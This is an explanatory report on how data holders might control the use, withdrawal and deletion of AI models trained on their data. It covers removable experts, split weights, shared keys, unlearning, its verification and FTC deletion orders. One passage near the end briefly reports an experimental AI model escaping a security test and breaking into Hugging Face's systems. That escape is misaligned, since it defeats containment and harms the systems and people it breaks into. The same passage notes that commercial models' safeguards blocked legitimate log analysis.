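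Perry and colleagues' main example is the Choral Data Trust, set up by the Serpentine gallery in London. It built a dataset with 15 British choirs for *The Call*, an exhibition by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The project appointed a data steward, worked out its rules with legal advisers, and let outside partners train models on the recordings. The choirs agreed to all this, but according to Perry and colleagues, the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

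Perry and colleagues criticise the word "federated" for this reason. On the federated social web, each community runs its own server and decides what to publish and whom to connect with. In federated learning, the participants do the computing and the organiser usually keeps the model. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, learns from what people type without collecting the text, but its users have no say over the model. The paper is an argument from a handful of art projects. It shows that careful consent to training can leave later use undecided even when everyone involved means well, but not how common this is elsewhere.

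Participants can settle who owns the trained model in their agreement, since federated averaging doesn't require the organiser to own it. *Development and Design of FLKit* (Pirmani, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide for medical teams, which recommends that partners agree before training how they will share, update and eventually retire the model. The guide leaves the partners to decide who should own it.

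Partners can also agree to give up control over how trained models are used. The Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance runs a registry of heart scans and lets each contributor decide whether its data may go into a particular study. But the registry's terms require researchers to release all results, including trained models, as open source (SCMR, 2023). Open release is good for science and prevents any one company from keeping the model to itself, but a contributor that objected to insurers using the model would have to refuse the study altogether.

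Joint ownership would not by itself give each contributor a veto. Under US copyright law, for example, one co-owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as it shares the proceeds. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights at all. The agreement therefore has to state what each partner may do with its copy, who must approve a release, and who can sue if someone breaks the terms.

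If the archive trained the vision model with four other archives, it could ask for a rule that all five must consent before anyone publishes the weights or supplies them to an armed force. A majority vote would be easier to work with, but the others could then outvote it. The archive has a good chance of getting its veto, since the group would lose a fifth of its partners if it left. It should insist on the veto before the first round of training, because after that its partners will have copies of a model that has learned from its photographs.

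## Models that need the data holder's permission to run

A partner with a copy of a jointly trained model can ignore the other partners' veto over its use, because the veto is only a promise. Several research groups have tried to build the veto into the model, so that the model runs worse or doesn't run if a data holder refuses. The holder then decides whether to consent when somebody wants to use the model, which may be years after training.

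### A model with removable parts

Ai2, the institute behind Dolma, released the language model FlexOlmo in July 2025. The model stores what it learned from each data holder in a separate module. It uses a common design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to a single holder's data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) instead gave each holder its own expert.

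The developer first trains an ordinary model on public text and gives every holder a copy. Each holder adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a duplicate of the public one, and trains only these new experts on its own data. It then sends in the experts without sharing the data. Because all the holders train their experts alongside the same frozen public model, the experts work together later even though they were not trained together.

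In the combined model, each layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\, M_i(x)$$

where $x$ represents the token entering the layer, $M_i$ is holder $i$'s expert, and $r_i$ is a list of numbers describing what that holder's data is about, which starts as an average over a sample of its documents. The better the token matches the description, the more the expert counts. To remove a holder, the operator deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$. No retraining is necessary, because no other expert ever trained on that holder's data. Removing data from an ordinary model is far harder. The guarantee lasts only as long as nobody fine-tunes or distils the combined model, since either could spread one expert's knowledge into other weights.

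Shi and colleagues started from a public model with 7 billion weights and added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The seven training collections only simulated private data. Most were public, although Reddit has since restricted access to its posts. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven added experts |
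|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Average over all categories | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 41%, but the averages in the table imply about 24%. The combined model also scored about 10% higher than the best earlier method of merging separately trained models.

Keeping the experts separate has drawbacks. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained jointly on the same data with twice the computation averaged 51.5. With equal computation and half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts also needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

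When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. A news publisher would still have little leverage in threatening to withdraw, because the public model alone came within five points of the full one. The owner of the mathematics collection would have much more leverage. The archive would have a similar amount if nobody else had outlined vehicles in aerial images, but its leverage would be closer to the publisher's if several others had.

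An operator can also include an expert for some users and leave it out for others. Shi and colleagues suggest using toxic text when researchers want to detect toxicity, but not in public products. A vision model built this way could run with the archive's expert for a road authority and without it for an army, which is very close to what the archive asked for.

Ai2 (2025) says the design "keeps data owners in control even after the model has been deployed". That is true only if the operator cooperates, because the operator has to delete the expert. Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights on Hugging Face, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using every expert, whatever its owner later decides.

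Holders of confidential records also face the risk that some of their data could be extracted from an expert trained on it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave FlexOlmo the opening of each, and had it generate ten continuations. They recovered near-copies of 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which had never trained on them. They advise holders of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy, which a hospital, for example, would have to do before contributing.

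### Asking the source each time

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, wants data holders to decide whether their data is used for individual predictions, an approach it calls attribution-based control. The position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, requires that users choose which sources an AI system relies on and that data holders choose which predictions their data will support. OpenMined believes that most holders keep their data out of AI because they can't yet make that choice.

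Training adds the effects of all sources together, and nobody can separate them afterward. OpenMined would therefore let a network mix only what many sources have in common, such as grammar and arithmetic, and would store facts specific to one source separately. Differential privacy could separate the two, because it suppresses whatever only one source contributes. RETRO, an existing model that looks up passages in an external database as it writes, suggests that storing facts separately need not make a model much worse. According to the paper, RETRO matched GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many weights.

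OpenMined acknowledges that its plan rests on three untested assumptions: that a network can separate common knowledge from specific knowledge, that the specific part can be divided by source, and that the parts work together efficiently. FlexOlmo provides some evidence for the last two. The paper's accuracy figures are less informative because they come from recognising handwritten digits, an easy task. Differential privacy cut accuracy on that task from 98.3% to 90% in one experiment, and a method that trains a separate "teacher" model for each source lost less than a percentage point.

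Separating the sources does not by itself give them control. The paper concedes that such a model is "still unilaterally controlled by whoever possesses a copy". OpenMined proposes having no complete model file to copy. Each source would keep its data, or weights derived from it, on its own server, answer requests over a network, and refuse any it chose to. It could also limit how much it shares in each answer, which OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* compares to using a chemist's dropper. The same piece suggests that a newspaper might share the evidence an article uncovered without sharing the article.

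Some of the technology for requiring a data holder's permission to run a model exists. OpenMined's *Protocol for Collective Intelligence* describes software that processes queries on the data holder's computers, returns only the results, and lets the holder set prices and access rules. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that OpenMined is building a network for 70 news organisations in Indonesia, whose articles an AI system will consult when answering questions.

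News suits this approach because readers want particular facts, which a model can look up. The language model that writes the answer can run without anyone's permission, but it can't access the newspapers' articles without their consent. The archive's customer instead wants skill at finding vehicles, which present methods store in a model's weights. To use OpenMined's approach, the archive would probably have to run a vehicle detector on its own server and answer requests one at a time.

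### Consent to a particular song

In an April 2026 paper, Hutiri and colleagues also propose a way to check consent each time a model runs. Artists would record what they allow in a registry, and anyone missing from it would count as having refused. Artists could change their terms, withdraw them or set an end date.

Suppose a user asks a music generator to create a song from "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. One program extracts the two names from the request, and a second looks them up. Grimes's entry, based on the terms of a real pilot scheme, allows people to use her voice with their own original material. "Rolling in the Deep" has no entry. The system refuses because the user wants to combine her voice with someone else's song, and it suggests a request that it would allow. If the user uploaded their own song, the system would generate the recording and credit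 Grimes.

The proposal also covers dissemination, meaning what happens to the recording afterwards. An artist could allow private listening but forbid use in advertising, or permit only some platforms. The system would compare these terms with the user's stated purpose and keep a log of downloads.

Hutiri and colleagues admit that nobody has established how accurate such checks would be, that users may try to trick them, and that it is unclear who should run the registry. They also say the system can't handle generic requests, because nobody can consent on behalf of a whole musical genre. This rules it out for the archive, because a request to find the vehicles in a photograph names no work or owner. The system would have nothing to look up, even if the model had learned to find vehicles entirely from the archive's pictures.

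### Splitting the weights

Holders can also divide the model so that none of them can run it alone. Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). In their example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest. For each prediction, Alice runs her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections for Alice's layer. Either of them can stop the model from working by refusing to cooperate.

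This protects Alice only if Bob can't cheaply replace her layer. Martic and colleagues measure the difficulty as

$$H(\alpha) = \inf_{T'} \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)}{C_T(\ell_\alpha)}\right]$$

where $C_T(\ell_\alpha)$ is the number of steps the original training took to reach a chosen level of performance, and $C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)$ is the number Bob needs to get back there using the retraining method $T'$. The formula takes the cheapest method available. A value of 1 means that Bob might as well start again, and a value near 0 means that Alice's layer gives her almost no control.

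For two image classifiers, fully restoring the model after losing one layer took about 40% as much training as the original model. Restoring it to somewhat lower performance often took much less. The number of weights in the missing layer hardly affected how much retraining was needed, so holding a small layer would protect Alice about as well as holding a large one. The 40% is an upper limit, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and a better one may exist.

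They also assumed that the attacker had all the training data. A defence contractor would not have the archive's photographs, but it would have its own pictures of armoured vehicles and might not care how well the model recognised bicycles. If the vision model had cost $50,000 to train, replacing a layer would cost at most about $20,000, which is very little for a weapons programme. Splitting protects a model much better if it cost $100 million to train.

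A split model needs only one exchange of messages per prediction. Whoever holds the first layer receives the customer's picture, so the archive could inspect these pictures if it held that layer. However, a split model would work as poorly for drones as a hosted model does.

Cryptography can give stronger protection but takes much more computation. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can read alone. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a model while its weights stay encrypted. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed shared control by either method as needing a proof of concept.

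### Three keys out of five

A cheaper use of cryptography is to encrypt the weights while nobody is using them and divide the key. Suppose the archive and its four partners train the vision model in a secure enclave, so that none of them keeps a readable copy, and agree that any three of the five must approve each deployment. The enclave encrypts the finished weights with a secret number $s$ and hides $s$ in a curve:

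$$f(x) = s + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 \pmod p$$

The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are random, and $p$ is a prime number. The first archive receives $f(1)$, the second $f(2)$, and so on. Three points determine the curve, but two are consistent with every possible value of $s$, so two archives together learn nothing about the key.

With the toy values $s = 7$, $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = 5$ and $p = 17$, the five shares are 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three archives can recover the key as $3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3)$, which is 45 − 48 + 10, or 7. A real key would have dozens of digits.

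When a road authority applies to use the model, three archives check that an enclave on the authority's computer runs the agreed program, then send it their shares of the key. The enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model for a year without letting anyone copy it. When a defence contractor applies and only two archives agree, its enclave can't decrypt the weights. Rebuilding the key takes a fraction of a second, but getting three organisations to decide will take much longer. Once decrypted, the model runs at whatever speed the enclave allows.

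Three partners could still outvote the archive. Requiring all five shares would give it the veto it wanted, but would delay more applications. If each archive independently answered 95% of applications on time, at least three would answer on time for 99.9% of applications, but all five would do so for only 77%. Requiring all five shares would also make the model permanently unusable if one archive went bankrupt and its share was lost.

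The enclave is as important as the voting rule because, if the archives sent their shares to an ordinary computer, the road authority could save the key and the decrypted weights and run the model again without permission.

### Models that work only with a key

A model lock removes some of the weights and uses them as the key. The rest of the file can then circulate freely, because it is useless without them. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rank the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and replace the weights of the top 5% with zeros. Writing the removed values back restores the model.

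They tested this on networks that classify images and text. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a locked model's accuracy was 1.02%, about the same as random guessing, and rose to 88.88% with its key.

Earlier locks failed when somebody fine-tuned the model. In the same experiments, three older methods let people without the key reach 76% to 93% accuracy after the model was adapted to a new task. Wang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the key weights during an update. Because the locked part never changes, the owner also only has to send out a new key.

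Authorised users sometimes lose accuracy because the other 95% of the weights can't adapt. The restricted update was three points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on one image dataset and eight points less accurate for one model that classified the sentiment of tweets, though it was slightly better on several other tasks. Once the weights are back in place, the lock adds no computation to each prediction. Keeping the key secret while the model runs is harder because secure memory is limited. Wang and colleagues note that many devices have about 10 megabytes of it, and a 5% key for a vision model with 300 million two-byte weights would take up 30 megabytes.

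A thief could try to retrain the missing weights. When Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 20% of the relevant data, they reached at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100 and 28.3% on pictures of clothing. Martic and colleagues had expected gaps scattered through every layer to be easy to fill, since networks usually tolerate them. Wang and colleagues remove the most important neurons, which may explain why their attack did so badly. But a defence contractor may have far more data than they gave the attacker. They also didn't run attacks that distil the locked model or add new parts to it, and relied instead on an analysis of one of the older locks. They have not tested the lock on models that generate text or images.

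In Wang and colleagues' design, the model's owner controls the key. The archive would benefit only if the developer gave it the key or a share of it, and they leave shared keys to future work.

### Who can stop asking

All these designs have the same weak point. Someone who obtains a complete, working copy of the model no longer needs permission.

| Design | What the archive could withhold | Who could run the model without asking |
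|---|---|---|
| Removable experts | Its expert | Anyone who copied the model before the archive withdrew |
| Live queries | Answers from its server | Nobody, although customers keep the answers they have |
| Consent registry | Its entry in the registry | The host, and anyone who obtains the weights |
| Split weights | Its layer | Anyone who retrains the missing layer |
| Three keys out of five | Its share, if two others also refuse | Anyone who breaks into an enclave or kept a readable copy |
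| Model lock | The key, if the developer hands it over | Any user who copies the key weights |

Supporters of these designs have several replies, one of which is to keep the parts on different computers permanently, as OpenMined proposes. How practical this is depends on where the model is split. A model split after its first layer exchanges messages once per prediction, but FlexOlmo has an expert from each holder in all 32 layers. If every holder ran its own expert and each exchange took 20 milliseconds, one token could take 0.64 seconds and a 200-token answer about two minutes. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* (August 2026) says that its approach works most easily when a system sends requests to separate, complete models, and that changing permissions becomes much harder once developers have merged the weights.

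A trusted third party could also host the whole model. An independent foundation could sign a contract with every data holder and every customer, switch off an expert when its owner objects, and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. OpenMined points out that a host is also a legally identifiable party to hold responsible. This would work well for the archive, and nearly as well for an ordinary model kept in a secure environment. Removable experts would still let one holder leave without shutting down the service for everyone, and shared keys would stop the foundation from supplying a new customer on its own.

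The holders would have to trust the foundation and pay for its computers. They would also have to consider where it was based, because a government that wanted the model for its army might be able to force a host in its own country to hand it over.

### Customers and purposes

Even a perfectly secure permission system needs a way to decide which requests to allow, and this can be hard. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves.

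OpenMined thinks verified claims could have let the provider make a narrow exception for Hugging Face, which could have proved its identity, shown that the logs came from its own computers, and stated what it wanted to do with them. A digital signature can establish identity, and other records can show where a file came from, but neither can establish what someone intends to do with the answer. For example, a customs office and an army could submit the same aerial photograph of lorries at a border crossing.

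Technical locks don't control what people use a trained model for either. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recode pictures so that only one chosen model can interpret them. That model's accuracy went from 80.3% to 80.2%, while other models' accuracy fell to about 0.1%. The researchers present this as a way to enforce limits on what pictures are used for, but it controls only which model can read them.

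A permission system can therefore enforce "no military customers" much more reliably than "no military use". But a ban on military customers would block some uses the archive might not mind, such as army engineers mapping flood damage, and would still admit a civilian mapping company that sold its results to the army. The archive could require such companies to name their clients before approval and at each renewal, but it would be relying on what they chose to tell it.

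## Withdrawing data: retraining, unlearning and model deletion

Suppose the archive learns that the developer has broken their agreement and sold the vision model to the defence contractor. The archive revokes its consent, much as a patient can under data protection law, and the developer deletes the 50,000 photographs. The contractor can still use its copy of the model, which runs without them. To affect the model, the archive would need it to be either deleted or changed through machine unlearning, which makes a trained model behave as if the developer had never used certain data.

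### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to unlearn the photographs is to discard the model and train a new one on the other 4.95 million images. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard", although it can be too expensive for the largest models. Researchers judge cheaper methods by how closely they match full retraining.

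Comparing two models weight by weight would not settle the matter, because chance affects training. The weights start out random and the batches come in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions, meaning all the models that training could produce and how likely each one is. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

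$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,A(D \setminus D_f) \in S\,]$$

Here $D$ is the full training set, $D_f$ is the withdrawn part, $A$ is the training method and $U$ is the unlearning method. The left side describes a developer that trained on the photographs and then removed them, and the right side describes one that never had them. If the two sides are equal, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the developer ever trained on the photographs.

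Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. A common version requires that

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S\,]}{\Pr[\,A(D \setminus D_f) \in S\,]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon = 0$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ any result is at most about 10% more or less likely than after full retraining.

Approximate methods usually adjust the existing weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which the developer records how much each batch changed the weights, then subtracts the changes that came from the withdrawn data. This is quick, but those changes affected every later batch, so some of the photographs' influence remains in later changes that the developer doesn't subtract. Other methods come with a mathematical proof that the result is close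 to a retrained model. According to Bogen and colleagues, these proofs depend on particular assumptions, and nearly all of them concern models that choose from a fixed set of answers, not generative models.

### Training in shards

A developer that expects withdrawals can prepare for them by using SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed. The developer divides its data into separate shards and trains one model on each. To classify a picture, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws an image, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

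With 20 shards, each would hold 250,000 of the vision model's 5 million images. If all the archive's photographs were in one shard, the developer would retrain one model on the remaining 200,000 images, about 4% of the work of retraining everything. If it had spread the photographs evenly across the shards, each would contain 2,500 of them. The developer would then have to retrain all 20 models on a total of 4.95 million images, so sharding would save nothing.

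Slicing can further reduce the computation needed. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. If a shard had 50 slices of 5,000 images each, the archive's photographs would fill ten of them. If those ten came last, the developer could go back to the weights it saved after slice 40.

Grouping the photographs makes them less useful, though. If nobody else had outlined vehicles, only one of the 20 models would learn to find them, and the other 19 would outvote it. The developer could use only that model's output for vehicles, but the model would then be much like a removable module in FlexOlmo. Running 20 models on every picture also takes about 20 times as much computation as running one.

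Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. They handled eight removal requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task, retraining from scratch took only 1.36 times as much work for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures cut the loss to about two points, but a developer can do this only if that model was never trained on the withdrawn data.

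The speed-ups were far below twentyfold because the requests were spread randomly across the data. Eight random requests would affect about seven of 20 shards on average, and sharding stops saving time once there are about three requests per shard. A developer with a few large suppliers can do better because it knows who might withdraw and can group the data by supplier.

### Checking that the data is gone

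The archive would want evidence that the developer had removed its photographs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides the available checks into those that examine a model's answers and those that examine its internal numbers. According to *SMS* (2025), any check must detect the data in the model before removal and find no trace of it afterwards. If the archive had planted a hidden mark in its photographs, it could test for the mark both times.

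A test that finds no trace of withdrawn data in a model would prove little, because a developer can change the model's answers without removing what it learned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built such a deception in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*. It succeeded 97.0% of the time when the model was supposed to have unlearned a whole category, and 97.7% of the time for individual items.

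Zhou and colleagues' own check compares the internal numbers that the original model and the supposedly unlearned one compute for the same items. If the developer has removed the archive's photographs, these numbers should change more for those photographs than for similar ones that stayed in the training set. The check was correct 98.9% of the time for categories and 94.9% for individual items, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. But it requires access to both models' internals, which the archive would get only through a contract or a court order. The archive would also have to confirm that the developer was running the version it inspected.

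Thudi and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that different data can produce the same weights. Each training step averages the weight changes computed from the images in a batch. If two photographs give changes of 2 and 4 to a weight, the average is 3, but two other photographs that give changes of 1 and 5 have the same average. Real models have far more weights, so a substitute batch will only match approximately, but the researchers found close substitutes for standard models and datasets.

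A developer could therefore leave its model untouched, replace the archive's photographs with other pictures in its training log, and claim it never used the archive's photographs. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would get the same weights, apart from small differences like those hardware normally causes. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor the log can prove removal. At most, a developer can prove that it ran a particular procedure, and only if it designed that procedure for outsiders to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) similarly calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable", since an auditor usually has no retrained model to compare with.

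The archive could ask the developer to retrain in a secure enclave that records which data is used. A proof of training data would also help, because the developer would have to commit to its dataset before training and could not choose substitutes afterwards.

### Removing influence and forbidding a use

Unlearning removes the influence of data, but it does not prohibit any particular use of the model. Even if the developer retrained the model from scratch under supervision, so that nobody doubted the photographs were gone, the army could still put the new model in its drones.

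Losing 1% of the training images would hardly affect the model if the lost images resembled the rest. A model's error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. If, for illustration, the error were proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of images, losing 1% of the images would multiply the error by $0.99^{-0.3}$, or about 1.003. A model that missed 10% of vehicles would then miss 10.03%. Any plausible exponent gives a small change.

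Unlearning could even make the army's position more secure. The archive's condition applied to models trained on its photographs, and the new model is not one of them, so the developer could sell it to the contractor without breaking any promise, unless the agreement said the ban would survive a withdrawal. An archive that supplied 1% of the images may therefore have more control if it leaves them in the model and keeps its claim under the contract.

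Withdrawal has much more effect when the data is scarce. For example, FlexOlmo's added experts improved its mathematics far more than its news writing, although that comparison covers all seven collections together, so it does not show what any one supplier contributed. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much worse a vision model performs when its only source of outlined vehicles withdraws. The loss could be large, at least until the contractor outlined enough vehicles of its own.

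But the retrained model would be just as bad at counting traffic. The archive could not withdraw its data for the army alone, so every other customer, including the road authority, would also lose the model's skill with vehicles. Removable modules avoid this problem, but only while a cooperative operator hosts the model.

Removing examples also doesn't guarantee that a model loses the abilities they helped it learn. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that can draw something like him, because generative models generalise from other material. Knowledge that a model appears to have lost can also return later.

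Developers of generative models therefore also use suppression, such as filters that block certain outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression can't control downstream use, because nobody can anticipate everything people might do with the outputs that get through. For example, a filter that stopped the vision model from outlining tanks could not control how people used its outlines of lorries.

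### Orders to destroy models

A model deletion order, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy the whole model, so nobody has to work out what each piece of data contributed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has obtained several such orders through settlements. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had promised not to use face recognition unless users chose it, then switched it on by default for most of them. The company had also kept photos from closed accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

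World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", whereas earlier settlements had let companies keep their algorithms. Another commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, saw orders to delete algorithms as a deterrent. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* quotes an article in which she and her co-authors hoped to convince companies that it was "not worth it" to train AI on illegally collected data.

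Military use was an early concern in the Everalbum case. NBC News asked the company whether users had agreed to let their photos train face recognition that it could sell to the police and the military (report carried by Euronews, 2019). The company then updated its privacy policy.

The company continued to do military work after the deletion order. By the time of the settlement it was operating as Paravision, which sells face recognition. A representative told Biometric Update that the order "reflects a change that has already taken place", because Paravision had released a new model in September 2020 that used no Ever users' data. The US Air Force had given the company a contract in May 2020, and Paravision (2022) announced additional funding for that contract in September 2022. The project uses face recognition to control access to buildings and online services at an Air Force software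 unit.

Checking who enters an office is a mild form of military use, and the FTC had not tried to forbid it. Still, the case shows that a company can replace the models it has to delete and keep its military customer.

Later settlements had broader terms. In March 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without the legally required parental notice and consent. The order gave the companies 90 days to destroy any "affected work product", which it defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. They had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury. If the archive's contract had a deletion clause with the same definition, the clause would cover the whole vision model even if the archive had supplied only 1% of the training data.

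The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, also covered copies held by others. It required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. But Rite Aid only had to give third parties the instruction, and one that ignored it would not necessarily have broken the law.

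These cases protected consumers. An archive whose customer broke a commercial contract would probably have to ask a court for similar relief, and it would have a better chance if the contract provided for deletion.

Deletion can also come too late to matter. In September 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly 3 million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to the face recognition company Clarifai. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that OkCupid set no formal contractual restrictions on how the data could be used. According to PPC Land, the FTC filed a complaint and proposed settlement against OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026, alleging that the transfer contradicted OkCupid's own privacy policy. The settlement barred the two companies from misrepresenting their data practices but imposed no fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid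 user photos* notes that the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

Clarifai gave two assurances, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photo data. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that any models built from the photos were also gone, and that it had never passed the data to anyone else. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC should have demanded more from the start. As reported, neither assurance covers copies of the models that customers might have received in the intervening eleven years.

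### The deletion terms in Anthropic's book settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires the company to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and all copies of those files, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic must certify in writing that it has done so. It may keep the copies it made by scanning books.

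The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any models. One objector asked for this, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overruled the objection on 20 July because the request went beyond the scope of the settlement (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* considered this a good result for Anthropic, which had to give up only the files, not its models.

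Anthropic stated in the settlement agreement that none of its commercially released language models had been trained on any part of the pirated collections. If so, deleting those models would not have removed anything learned from the pirated files. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. The authors gave up only claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and kept any claims about the models' outputs.

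Anthropic may keep some of the pirated files past the 30-day deletion deadline, because the agreement exempts anything the company is legally required to preserve. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, in which those files could be evidence. It also reports three appeals against the approval order, two of them by law firms seeking a share of the fees.

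The authors' bargaining power came mainly from the damages they could seek. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for 482,460 books. An archive suing over a broken contract could not threaten a developer with a comparable sum, so a right to have the model deleted could matter more to the archive than it did to the authors.

### Deletion as a threat

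Suppose the archive's contract requires the developer to destroy every model trained on the photographs if the developer breaks the ban on military use. A supplier of 1% of the data could then put the whole model at risk. If the model had cost $50,000 to train, the developer would lose about that much, plus its income while it trained a replacement. That loss might deter the developer from selling to the contractor, depending on how much the contractor offered.

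Sharded training would weaken the threat, because making withdrawal cheaper would also make it cheaper for the developer to break its promise. If the archive's photographs were all in one of 20 shards, the developer could destroy that shard's model and train a replacement for about $2,000.

The threat would be powerful against a model that cost $100 million, but the developer would probably refuse to sign such a clause. If twenty suppliers each had one, any of them could threaten the whole model over a minor breach. A court might also consider the remedy excessive. Bogen and colleagues, discussing the GDPR's right to erasure, say that reading the law to require deletion of an entire model at one person's request would probably be extreme. The archive might have more success with a narrower clause that applied only if the developer sold the model to an armed force or published its weights.

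The clause would have to deter the developer before the first copy left its servers. Once the volunteers have put their smaller version online, a court can make the developer destroy its own copy, but the contractor will still have one. NIH had a list of who had downloaded its genomic data, but neither the archive nor the developer has one for the volunteers' version. Enforcing the clause at that stage would deprive the road authority of the traffic counts it got from the developer's service, but it wouldn't stop the army's drones from finding vehicles.

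## Stopping a prohibited use in deployment, with military use as the test

Whoever operates a deployed model decides what it does next. To stop the army from using the vision model in its drones, someone would have to notice the use and be able to interrupt it. The archive can do neither, so it has to rely on the developer, a contractor or a government.

Developers set their own limits in acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses. Customers accept these policies when they open an account or take a licence. How a developer can respond to a breach depends largely on where the model runs.

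### Where the model runs

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop | Who stands between the archive and the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Accounts, requests and answers | Any customer's access, at once | The developer |
| A customer's closed network | What the customer chooses to report | Future versions and renewals | The developer, and often a contractor |
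| Anywhere, from published weights | Nothing, unless the user reveals it | Nothing, in practice | The developer and any number of redistributors |

A company that hosts a service can quickly stop a customer from using it once it decides to. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services involved. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files.

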